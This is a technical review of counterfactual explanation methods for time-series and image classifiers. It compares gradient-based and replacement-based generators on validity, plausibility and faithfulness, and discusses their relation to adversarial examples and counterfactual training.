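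The same study shows how much a fixed distance limit can affect whether a search reaches another class. On handwritten digits, two networks differed in accuracy by about one percentage point but in search success by 65 points. Gemou and colleagues used the same limit for both networks, and it may have been loose in one network's representation and strict in the other's, because different networks can spread the same data over very different distances.

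Pulling the search towards real data can even help it reach the target class. In one example from Gemou and colleagues, a plain search failed to turn an 8 into a 3, while a search with an added pull towards real 3s succeeded and ended about half as far from them (6.06 instead of 11.32). The researchers describe the limits as unchanged, but they also rescaled the step size and the permitted distance, so a larger budget may explain part of the improvement.

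### How long a plausible edit must be

Premise 3 depends on what "plausible" means. If the edited input must resemble the target class, the edit must be at least as long as the distance from the original input to the edge of that class, so distant classes need long edits. The density condition of Artelt and Hammer and the soft-DTW method of Kostrzewa and colleagues fit this pattern, since both produced edits that were more plausible and also larger.

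If the result only has to look like some real recording, a much shorter edit may be enough. Suppose the classifier mistakes one fingertip recording for a peg recording. An edit that turns another fingertip window into that recording is valid and looks entirely real, however far away the true peg recordings are. Such an edit exposes the classifier's mistake but doesn't show what a peg movement looks like.

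Sparsity, like distance, can conflict with plausibility. *NICE* cites earlier studies that found an inherent trade-off between sparsity and plausibility. Changing one feature by a lot may produce an unusual combination of values that changing several related features together might avoid. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that a larger edit can return to the data distribution after a smaller one has left it, so their search keeps considering larger edits in the same direction after it finds a valid outlier.

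### A benchmark in which replacement always succeeded

Kan and colleagues compared six methods on 20 single-channel and 10 multichannel datasets, using three types of neural network. Native Guide ran only on the single-channel data and CoMTE only on the multichannel data. The other four were SETS, Wachter's method, returning the nearest unlike neighbour whole, and TSEvo, which evolves a population of edits by random changes and recombination. Each edit had to change the prediction to the class the network had originally given the second-highest probability.

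Native Guide, CoMTE and the nearest unlike neighbour always produced a valid edit. The neighbour also ranked first for plausibility, as expected of a real recording. Native Guide ranked second on both types of network it could explain, and CoMTE also did well.

On the same two types of network, Native Guide made the second-smallest total change, after Wachter's method, and had the smallest maximum change to any single reading. The second most likely class is often one of the closest, so a short replacement may have been enough in many cases. CoMTE's edits were larger because it copies whole channels.

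Wachter's method stopped after 500 steps without finding a valid edit for at least some inputs in almost every single-channel dataset, though this happened less often with the two convolutional networks. On multichannel data, it took more than an hour per input ten times in a row on six of the 13 datasets that Kan and colleagues first tried, so they left the method out of those results.

These failures may not be typical of gradient search. Kan and colleagues took their version of Wachter's method from the study that introduced Native Guide, in which Delaney and colleagues used a gradient-free optimiser. If Kan and colleagues kept that optimiser, their results show the limits of a slower search without gradients. The steep rise in running time with longer recordings would fit the use of such a search.

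SETS failed because it ran out of patterns that belong to a single class. On one dataset of computers' electricity use, some classes had no such patterns, so every attempt to reach them failed. Kan and colleagues suggest that storing more patterns per class might help.

TSEvo's counterfactuals were always valid but ranked poorly for plausibility. The method can insert pieces of real recordings, but it places them at random, which Kan and colleagues suspect puts movements in the wrong order.

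One recording from GunPoint shows that a smaller change can be less plausible than a larger one. Wachter's method added a zigzag that visibly changed only two of the 150 readings. Native Guide changed much more, replacing the whole peak of the movement, but the result was smooth and close to the training data. TSEvo added a bump on the way down and a sudden jerk near the end, as if the actor had moved the hand away and instantly returned it. SETS inserted a dip at the wrong scale, followed by a gap that does not occur in the training data.

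A second example, using pedestrian counts from Melbourne's Chinatown, gave a similar result. Wachter's method added a sudden crowd at seven in the evening, larger than any in the training data at that hour. Native Guide made a larger edit that was easier to understand. It replaced the counts from midnight to four in the morning, showing that more people are out late at night on weekends.

### Why the hand-movement experiment gave the opposite order

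In the hand-movement experiment, the gradient-based generators succeeded in more than 80% of attempts and the replacement-based ones in at most 30%. Kan and colleagues let a replacement grow until it covered the whole recording but stopped Wachter's method after 500 steps, whereas Zaidi and colleagues allowed their replacement-based generators to change only selected windows.

The benchmark's setup supports this explanation. The Native Guide code that Kan and colleagues used stops by default once the replaced stretch reaches 500 readings. Six of their 20 datasets have longer recordings, and the limit prevented the method from producing some edits. Native Guide always succeeded once they raised the limit to the full length of the recording, so how reliable the method looks can depend on this one setting.

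Limiting where a generator may edit also affects the two families differently. NEPO, like the replacement-based generators, changed only selected windows in the hand recordings, but it could set the joint angles there to any value. In the rigid pair from the four-window example, two swaps bring the total score exactly to 0, because the neighbour's best windows score 3 and 2. A gradient-based generator could edit the same two windows until the first scored 4, which would bring the total to 1 and cross the boundary. It would succeed by making the classifier rate that window as more typical of the target class than the neighbour's own window.

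The studies also differed in what they edited, with Zaidi and colleagues using typical windows near the centre of each class and Kan and colleagues using ordinary test recordings, some of which probably lay near a boundary. Each hand-movement classifier had only two classes, so there was no easier class to aim for. Both differences would make replacement harder in the hand-movement experiment, even with equal budgets.

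Refoyo and Luengo (2025), in *Multi-SpaCE*, compare replacement-based methods on ten multichannel datasets. CoMTE's validity averaged 98%. AB-CF and DiscoX, which replace stretches of a fixed length, averaged 56% and 29%, counting as zero two datasets on which DiscoX returned no valid edit. Refoyo and Luengo attribute the low validity of AB-CF and DiscoX to their greedy searches and say that the fixed lengths mainly cause unnecessary changes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the budget. It does show that copying from real examples does not by itself make a method reliable or unreliable.

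### Reaching every class of image

A method that can reach the second most likely class may still fail to reach most of the others. Kareem and colleagues tested this by applying five methods to images, with every possible target class. They used six networks trained on handwritten digits and three trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

All five methods adjust an image step by step to reduce a loss, so they belong with the gradient-based generators, and none copies pieces of real images. They differ in what they adjust:

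- alibi-CF follows Wachter's method and changes the pixels directly.
- alibi-Proto-CF also changes pixels, but an autoencoder and a typical example of the target class guide the search.
- Min-Edit searches the latent space of an image generator for an image with the target label.
- C-Min-Edit does the same with a penalty for distance from the original.
- PIECE first finds features of the original that would be unusual in the target class and alters them. It then searches the same latent space for an image that has the altered features.

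The table gives the share of attempts that missed the intended class and the share of images for which a method reached no other class. Both include searches that ran out of time.

| Method | Missed the intended class: digits | Photographs | Reached no class: digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 31% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Min-Edit | 38% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| PIECE | 73% | 25% | 21% | 1% |
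| alibi-CF | 39% | 8% | 23% | 0% |
| alibi-Proto-CF | 33% | 34% | 0% | 0% |

alibi-Proto-CF found a way out of the original class for every image but missed about a third of the intended classes. A test with one easy target per image would have given it a perfect score.

Most of these failures seem to come from the search, not from a lack of plausible images. Kareem and colleagues name three likely causes: the methods reach their iteration limits, unsuitable settings restrict the search too much, and some of the code has bugs. In the three methods that use an image generator, the loss sometimes kept rising, which suggests the search was stuck. Leaving out the searches that ran out of time raised PIECE's success rate for nearly every pair of digits, though never to 100%.

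Many of alibi-CF's failures come from one faulty setup. The method produced almost no edits for one of the six digit networks, whose weights the researchers had converted from another format. Alibi-CF reached the intended class 61% of the time overall, which implies about 73% on the other five networks if all six counted equally.

A comparison of C-Min-Edit and PIECE is evidence against a general trade-off. On digits, C-Min-Edit reached the intended class about two and a half times as often as PIECE. Yet its successful edits were about as large as PIECE's (an average Euclidean distance of 15.7 against 15.5) and about as similar to real images of the target class (0.56 against 0.57). Because these averages exclude failed edits, they may understate C-Min-Edit's advantage. A better search can therefore reach the intended class more often without making the edits larger or less plausible.

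The photographs were easier to edit than the digits for four of the five methods, although the photograph classifiers were much less accurate (58% to 84%, compared with 95% to 99%). This resembles the weak link between accuracy and rigidity in the hand recordings. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and Kareem and colleagues suggest that a better image generator may partly explain why the photographs were easier to edit.

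Success also depended on the pair of classes. PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts and a 5 into a 6 in 55%, but a 7 into a 6 in only 9% and a 0 into a 1 in 10%. Kareem and colleagues conclude that similar-looking classes are easier to move between, as premise 3 implies. But their example of a hard pair, 0 to 7, is a poor one, because it succeeded in 31% of attempts, slightly above PIECE's average.

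Success also depended on the direction of the change. PIECE turned a 9 into a 4 in 33% of attempts and a 4 into a 9 in 57%. The distance between two classes is the same in both directions, so distance alone cannot explain the difference.

### Mapping the trade-off with Pareto fronts

A program can search for the best compromises instead of fixing a budget in advance. An edit is Pareto-optimal if no other edit is better on one goal without being worse on another. The set of all such edits is the Pareto front. If plausible edits are always longer, the front shows how much extra length each gain in plausibility requires.

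*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes the four goals of MOC, an early method from 2020. They include validity, a small distance from the original and a small distance from the nearest training example. The 2025 method ranks its goals by priority instead of treating them as equals. If validity ranked first, an edit that fails to change the label could never be chosen over one that succeeds just because it is smaller.

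In *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to images and three-dimensional shapes. They measured plausibility with a network trained to tell real images from generated ones, edit size by how far the edit moved the generator's controls, and reach by how much the classifier's output changed. A genetic algorithm then evolved a population of 100 edits over 50 generations.

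For a shoe classifier, the edits along the front kept the shape of a man's shoe and mainly changed its colour. Del Ser and colleagues traced this to a bias in the training images. But they examined only one image for each of six classifiers, so we cannot tell from their fronts how steep the trade-off usually is. An edit also does not have to be valid to be on the front. The unedited image is on it, because any change would make the edit larger.

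Multi-SpaCE requires counterfactuals to be valid. It replaces some of the input's readings with those of its nearest unlike neighbour, using a genetic algorithm to search for edits that have a high target-class score, change few readings, keep the changes in few separate stretches and add little reconstruction error. An edit that misses the neighbour's class loses 100 points on each of these four goals, which otherwise range over about one point each, so a valid edit always beats an invalid one.

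The search begins by copying about 20% of the readings. If it has found no valid edit after 50 generations, it starts again with 40%, and so on up to the whole recording. Every edit was valid on all 25 datasets that Refoyo and Luengo tested. Like Native Guide, the method avoids failure by copying more readings when needed, and it uses the front to keep the edits small.

Its plausibility results were mixed. On multichannel data, its edits had the best average rank on two of three outlier tests and came second on the third. One of those two tests measured an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which the method also optimises. On single-channel data, the method ranked between second and fifth, although some of the methods ahead of it had low validity. Refoyo and Luengo used fixed weights for the four goals to select one edit from each front, and did not report how plausibility changed along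 the front.

De Oliveira and colleagues come closer to measuring how much is lost by requiring plausibility. They compared the fronts of MAPOCAM and P2CE by hypervolume, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a front offers better compromises. The goals were three measures of edit size, and P2CE also had to avoid outliers. On the Adult data, this requirement lowered the hypervolume from 0.58 to 0.48 for the tree-based classifier and from 0.42 to 0.40 for the neural network. The drop was smaller for the neural network even though MAPOCAM's edits were outliers far more often with it. Implausible edits can therefore be common and still be avoided with little loss in hypervolume, perhaps because a plausible edit of nearly the same size is often available. Some of the loss may also come from approximations in P2CE's search.

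### Conflicts that remain without a budget

Even with an unlimited budget, a person may be unable to change some features. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) sets out the problem with separate conditions for what a person can do and what is plausible:

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\ \text{cost}(\delta; x) \quad \text{such that } h(x+\delta) \ne h(x),\ \ \delta \in F,\ \ x+\delta \in P .$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $F$ the set of feasible changes and $P$ the set of plausible results. The formula does not limit the size of the change, but it may still have no solution. Copying a whole real example no longer works if that example differs from the person in a feature that cannot change.

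One person in the Adult data shows how a trade-off can arise. The person is unmarried, has no degree and works 30 hours a week, and a neural network gives them a 32% probability of a high income. P2CE found three plausible edits that would raise this probability to at least 50%. One adds a degree, one raises the working week to 52 hours, and one adds a capital gain and six hours of work a week. All three also change the person's marital status to married. MAPOCAM and the older method DiCE found edits that leave marital status unchanged, but the outlier test flagged them all, including one with a 97-hour working week. If marital status had to stay fixed, the only edits left in these lists would be implausible. A plausible edit might still exist, because none of the listed edits changes more than three features.

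P2CE can sometimes detect that no valid edit exists. It uses SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, to estimate the highest score that the changeable features could produce. Suppose these features currently contribute −0.05 to this person's score of 0.32, and could contribute at most 0.08. The highest possible score is then about

$$0.32 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.45 ,$$

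which is below 0.5, so no change to these features would be enough. This is an estimate and not a proof. P2CE takes the maximum contributions from observed data, and a feature's contribution can shift when other features change.

When the target class has few examples, the nearest one may be far away, and it is harder to judge whether a new edit fits the class. If the classifier recognises none of the examples, there may be no plausible edit. This can happen with a class that makes up 2% of the data even if the classifier is 98% accurate, because the classifier could reach that accuracy without ever predicting the class. A gradient search might still find an input that gets the rare label, but that input would be unlike any known member of the class.

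A conflict can also remain if the steps between the input and the counterfactual must be plausible too. A method such as FACE cannot cross a gap in the data wider than its longest permitted step, so it may not reach a class on the other side.

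## What an implausible or failed counterfactual says about the classifier

A counterfactual edit that leaves the data manifold may accurately describe what a classifier responds to but be useless for showing a person a realistic alternative to their own case.

In the two-feature example, the classifier's score is $x_1 + 3x_2$, but every real input has $x_2 = 0$. The gradient edit, $(0.2, 0.6)$, changes $x_2$ three times as much as $x_1$, which matches the ratio of the weights. It reflects the classifier accurately but ends at a point that resembles no real input. The edit along the line, $(2, 0)$, stays realistic, but it would be the same whatever the weight on $x_2$, so it can't reveal that the classifier is most sensitive to a feature that never varies. A developer looking for weaknesses needs the gradient edit, while a loan applicant deciding what to do next needs the realistic one.

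### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Because a plain gradient search produces nearly the same edits as an adversarial attack, one can ask whether an implausible edit is an explanation at all. Freiesleben (2022), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, separates the two by the true label of the edited input and by how close it must be to the original. A counterfactual is the closest input with a different label:

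$$\arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{such that } f(x') \ne f(x) .$$

An adversarial example only has to lie within some distance $\epsilon$ of the original, but its new label must be wrong:

$$d(x, x') < \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne f(x), \qquad f(x') \ne y_{\text{true}}(x') .$$

Counterfactuals and adversarial examples cannot be the same thing, mainly because a perfect classifier would still have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. A 3 can be changed into a similar-looking 9, but an adversarial example requires the classifier to make a mistake. In a loan application, for example, a higher salary that would have secured the loan is a counterfactual, while getting the loan by falsely claiming to own two more pets is an attack.

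This criterion is harder to apply off the manifold because, as Freiesleben acknowledges, an unrealistic input may have no true label. If a classifier assigns "clothes peg" to a trembling trace that no hand could produce, people might disagree about whether the label is wrong or there is no right answer.

Freiesleben argues that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, since a more distant one may include changes that made no difference. If a counterfactual changed an applicant's gender as well as their income, gender would look like a cause of the decision even if the classifier ignored it. Most replacement-based edits fail this closeness condition because they copy whole stretches or channels. Freiesleben allows that such edits may still be useful explanations, but they would not be counterfactuals in the strict sense.

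In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) attribute the difference to what the changed features mean to people. The calculation is the same in both cases, but income and body-mass index mean something to the person who receives the explanation, while the redness of one pixel does not. They suggest that a network's hidden neurons could provide that meaning. In their invented example, the network would have labelled a picture "car" instead of "building" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. But researchers have found clear meanings for only some neurons.

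Freiesleben objects that the meaning of the features cannot define the difference between adversarial examples and counterfactuals, because researchers have built attacks on tabular data, where features are meaningful, and useful counterfactuals for images, where single pixels are not. Hand recordings fall somewhere in between, because the angle of a thumb joint means something to a person, but a change to one of its 150 readings hardly does.

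### Can an impossible input explain anything?

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to come from possible worlds. The two-feature example gives this view some support, because flipping the sign of the leftover weight changes the gradient edit without affecting how any real input is classified. Someone who only deals with real inputs has no use for an edit that depends on that sign. Delaney and colleagues make a related point about images, that an edit people cannot perceive is not a plausible explanation for them.

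Browne and Swift reply that supposedly impossible images do occur. Adversarial images have fooled classifiers even after researchers printed them and photographed the prints with poor cameras, and an attacker can plant such images. Browne and Swift also reject Wachter and colleagues' suggestion that a better distance measure would solve the problem. Other researchers have fooled networks by changing a single pixel, which is the sparsest possible edit but explains nothing to a person.

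Ordinary noise can make the off-manifold slope matter too. If a faulty sensor shifts $x_2$ by 0.1, an input at $x_1 = -0.2$ scores $-0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1$ and gets the wrong label. An input at $x_1 = -2$ would need a shift of more than 0.67 to be mislabeled. An implausible edit therefore matters much more when noise, faults or attackers may alter the classifier's inputs than when those inputs are always clean.

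The same dispute affects methods that score the importance of each part of a recording by replacing it and measuring how much the prediction changes. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *GRAIL* that the usual fillers, such as a flat line or noise, often dominate the result, so their method generates realistic replacements instead. They measured faithfulness with both realistic and unrealistic replacements. On synthetic data, GRAIL scored 0.872 in the realistic test and −0.184 in the unrealistic one, while an older method scored −0.298 and 0.548, respectively. Each method did better when tested with the kind of replacement it uses, so measured faithfulness also depends on which inputs the test considers.

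### Faithfulness to the classifier

A separate generative model can make an edit plausible, but part of the explanation then comes from that model. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues illustrate this in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, where they used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. Wachter's method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the 9, and another method returned something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches an autoencoder's latent space, produced a much more believable 7. The network classified all three as 7s with high confidence, so validity cannot show which one best describes the network. The believable 7 may mainly reflect what the autoencoder has learned about sevens.

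Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it follows the real distribution of the target class, $p(x \mid y^+)$. They call it faithful if it follows the distribution that the classifier has learned, $p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$, where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights. A classifier does not normally come with such a distribution, so they construct one. They define the energy $E_\theta(x \mid y^+)$ as minus the target class's logit and treat inputs with low energy as likely. To draw a sample, they start from random numbers and repeat

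$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla E_\theta(x_j \mid y^+) + \epsilon\, r_j ,$$

where $r_j$ is random noise. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from such samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the target class.

Their generator, ECCCo, follows the gradient of

$$\text{loss}(x', y^+) + \lambda_1\, \text{cost}(x') + \lambda_2\, E_\theta(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x') .$$

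The loss moves the input towards the target label, the cost keeps it near the original, and the energy term makes it faithful to the classifier. The last term, $\Omega$, penalises inputs for which several labels are possible. It relies on conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to turn a classifier's scores into a set of possible labels.

The table gives results on Californian house prices for groups of ordinary networks and groups of joint energy models, which are classifiers that also learn to generate realistic inputs. Lower values are better.

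| Classifier | Generator | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's edits were the most faithful and the least plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues interpret these implausible edits as an accurate picture of networks that have not learned what real data look like. For the joint energy models, ECCCo's edits were much more plausible, and REVISE's were just as faithful. Faithfulness and plausibility conflict less when the classifier has learned the data well.

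The evidence is weaker on handwritten digits. With an ordinary network, unfaithfulness was 0.243 for ECCCo, 0.247 for Wachter's method and 0.248 for REVISE, a difference of about 2%. ECCCo also lowers the same energy that defines the samples used to measure unfaithfulness, so some of its lead comes from the choice of metric.

A deeper problem with the definition is that, for a classifier that has only learned to tell classes apart, $p_\theta$ depends partly on something that never affects the classifier's decisions. Adding the same amount to every class's logit changes the energy but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If that amount varies from input to input, two classifiers can assign the same probabilities to every input and still have different "faithful" counterfactuals.

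*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a simpler check from earlier research, in which an explanation fails if it stays the same after someone randomises the model's weights, because it then explains nothing about the model. A nearest unlike neighbour chosen by its recorded label fails this check because the classifier plays no part in the choice. Native Guide's edit would usually change, since the classifier determines which stretch to copy and when to stop.

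### What a failed replacement can mean

A replacement-based edit can fail because the neighbour is poor, the edit budget is too small, or the classes are far apart. Copying the entire neighbour is a quick first check. If the label still does not change, the classifier does not assign the neighbour to the target class, and the failure is not evidence about the distance between the classes. The neighbour's recorded label may even be wrong. Zaidi and colleagues cite a study of posture data in which about 10% of the test labels were incorrect.

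If the full copy works, the next step is to raise the budget gradually to find how much of the recording has to change. If an edit fails at 50% of the window and succeeds at 55%, the budget caused the failure, and calling the boundary rigid would be misleading. If the edit needs 95%, a different neighbour may still allow a smaller edit, for example one in which the hand closes at the same moment as in the input.

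If dozens of well-aligned neighbours change the predicted class only when they replace nearly the whole window, the classifier probably relies on evidence spread throughout the recording. A chain of real recordings could still connect the two movements.

### Using both families on one boundary

Running a gradient-based and a replacement-based generator on the same input narrows down the causes:

| Gradient-based edit | Replacement-based edit | What follows | What remains open |
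|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | Some change to this input flips the label | Whether distance, budget or neighbour stopped the replacement |
| Fails | Succeeds | A valid edit exists and the gradient search missed it | Whether a flat slope, a step limit or a penalty stopped the search |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Both kinds of edit can cross the boundary | Whether they cross it for the same reason |
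| Fails | Fails | Neither search found a valid edit | Whether one exists |

When only the gradient-based edit succeeds, its plausibility helps explain why the replacement failed. If the edit ends near real examples of the target class, a realistic edit was available, so the replacement probably failed because of its budget or the neighbour it used. If the edit ends far from them, it is more likely that the classes are far apart, but the gradient search may have missed a realistic edit because it followed the smallest change.

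Zaidi and colleagues propose trusting boundaries on which the generators agree and reporting the rest as sensitive to the choice of generator. This is sensible, but the amount of disagreement does not measure rigidity. Their four generators disagreed less on T1–T3, one of the two most rigid pairs, than on T2–T3, because NEPO mostly failed on T1–T3 as well.

Agreement between the two methods can also be misleading. A gradient-based edit may flip the label by adding a tremor, and a replacement-based edit may do so by adding a jump where a copied piece begins. Both edits would be valid, but neither would show that the classifier recognises a peg movement. One check is to smooth both edits and run the classifier again. If the original label returns, the classifier was probably responding to the tremor or the jump.

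Gradient-based and replacement-based methods can fail together when they share a restriction. For example, NEPO and GACP both edit only selected windows, so if those windows are poorly chosen, both methods could fail to cross a boundary that other edits cross easily.

### Training a classifier to have plausible counterfactuals

If a faithful counterfactual is implausible because of what the classifier has learned, one remedy is to change the classifier. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, run a gradient search during training and use its results as corrections. They choose a random target class for each of a sample of training inputs, search for a counterfactual $x'$, and pick a real example $x^+$ of the target class. They then add this penalty to the usual training loss:

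$$E_\theta(x^+ \mid y^+) - E_\theta(x' \mid y^+) .$$

Reducing the first penalty raises the target class's logit for the real example and lowers it for the counterfactual, so unrealistic edits gradually stop reaching the target class. A second penalty takes the early stages of each search, when no feature has changed much, and treats them as adversarial examples that should keep their original label. A third keeps the energies from growing too large.

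In the two-feature example, the first penalty changes the leftover weight on $x_2$, which ordinary training could not change because $x_2$ is zero in all the real data but not in the counterfactual. The penalty's derivative with respect to the weights is $x' - x^+$, which equals $(-3.8, 0.6)$ when the gradient edit ends at $x' = (-1.8, 0.6)$ and the real example is $x^+ = (2, 0)$. A training step moves the weights in the opposite direction, so the weight on $x_1$ rises and the weight on $x_2$ falls.

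Altmeyer and colleagues tested small networks on nine datasets, mainly using ECCCo to search for counterfactuals. The average distance from valid counterfactuals to real target-class examples fell by about 16% overall. It fell by 59% on artificial data arranged in circles, by about 10% on three of the four real tabular datasets and by 6% on handwritten digits. It did not change significantly on the Adult income data or on an artificial dataset with overlapping classes. The networks also became much more robust to attacks. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, except for a substantial drop on one credit dataset.

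Validity fell on four of the nine datasets:

| Dataset | Validity: ordinary training | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Card defaults | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Overlapping classes | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Circles | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Each of the other four | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The searches in this test used a fixed step size and at most 50 steps. Training had removed many of the easy, implausible ways across the boundary, so some searches ran out of steps before reaching the target. Altmeyer and colleagues expect longer searches or larger steps to raise validity again.

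More steps did not always mean a larger edit. Valid edits became shorter on four datasets and longer on four, with no clear change on Adult. With ordinary training, ECCCo's edits may already have been long without ending near real data. The plausibility figures cover only valid edits, so the improvement of about 10% on card defaults excludes the 28% of searches that failed.

Altmeyer and colleagues do not regard the lower validity as a flaw. Other researchers have proposed limiting how much effort a counterfactual may require, because a valid edit is of little use if nobody can carry it out. A similar limit on implausibility would stop absurd edits from counting as successes.

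The experiments also support the concern about separate generative models. When REVISE supplied the counterfactuals during training, plausibility usually improved less and sometimes got worse. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute this to its autoencoder, which makes the edits realistic whatever the classifier has learned and so leaves training less to correct. Counterfactual training alters the classifier, so it cannot explain an existing one as it stands, but it also worked when they used it only for the second half of training.

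### How people edit misclassified images

In the main part of the study by Delaney and colleagues, 42 computer science students each edited 50 handwritten digits that a network had misread. The students saw the network's label and the correct one, and could draw or erase to help the network read the digit correctly. The researchers asked half of them to make the smallest possible changes. In a pilot study, five students edited 30 doodles.

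The researchers averaged everyone's drawings for each image and compared the average with edits from four methods: Wachter's, CEM-PN, VLK and REVISE. The last three use autoencoders to keep their edits realistic, and none of the four copies pieces of real images.

On digits, people made significantly larger edits than Wachter's method, CEM-PN and VLK. REVISE changed more than people did by Manhattan distance and about as much by Euclidean distance. When asked for the smallest possible changes, people made smaller edits, but they still changed more than the methods designed to make small edits. Averaging the drawings may understate how much each person changed, because differing edits partly cancel out, so a typical individual edit could have been larger than REVISE's.

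The researchers also measured how well the edited digits fitted the correct class. Higher is better in every column of the table. Confidence is the network's average probability for the correct class when random neurons are switched off. The last column is a simple classifier's accuracy when trained only on the edited digits, as a percentage of its accuracy when trained on typical real ones.

| Source of the edit | Confidence | Local outlier score | Usefulness as training data (%) |
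|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.06 | 50.05 |
| Wachter | 0.62 | 0.04 | 42.72 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.04 | 43.17 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.08 | 49.25 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 0.32 | 45.76 |

People's edits scored by far the highest on confidence, but they were only slightly better than VLK's as training data, and REVISE did much better on the outlier test. So whether people make more plausible edits depends partly on the measure.

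These edits are evidence of what people consider a good example, not of what the network had learned. Participants knew only that the network had given the wrong label. When it mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, they added rotor blades because they know what helicopters look like, but the network might have been responding to something else.

The task also differs from the usual one because each image already belonged to the target class. A tiny edit that makes the network classify a 5 correctly is not an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition, since the new label is right. To turn a correctly classified 5 into a 3, people would have to change what the image shows, and they might make different kinds of edits.
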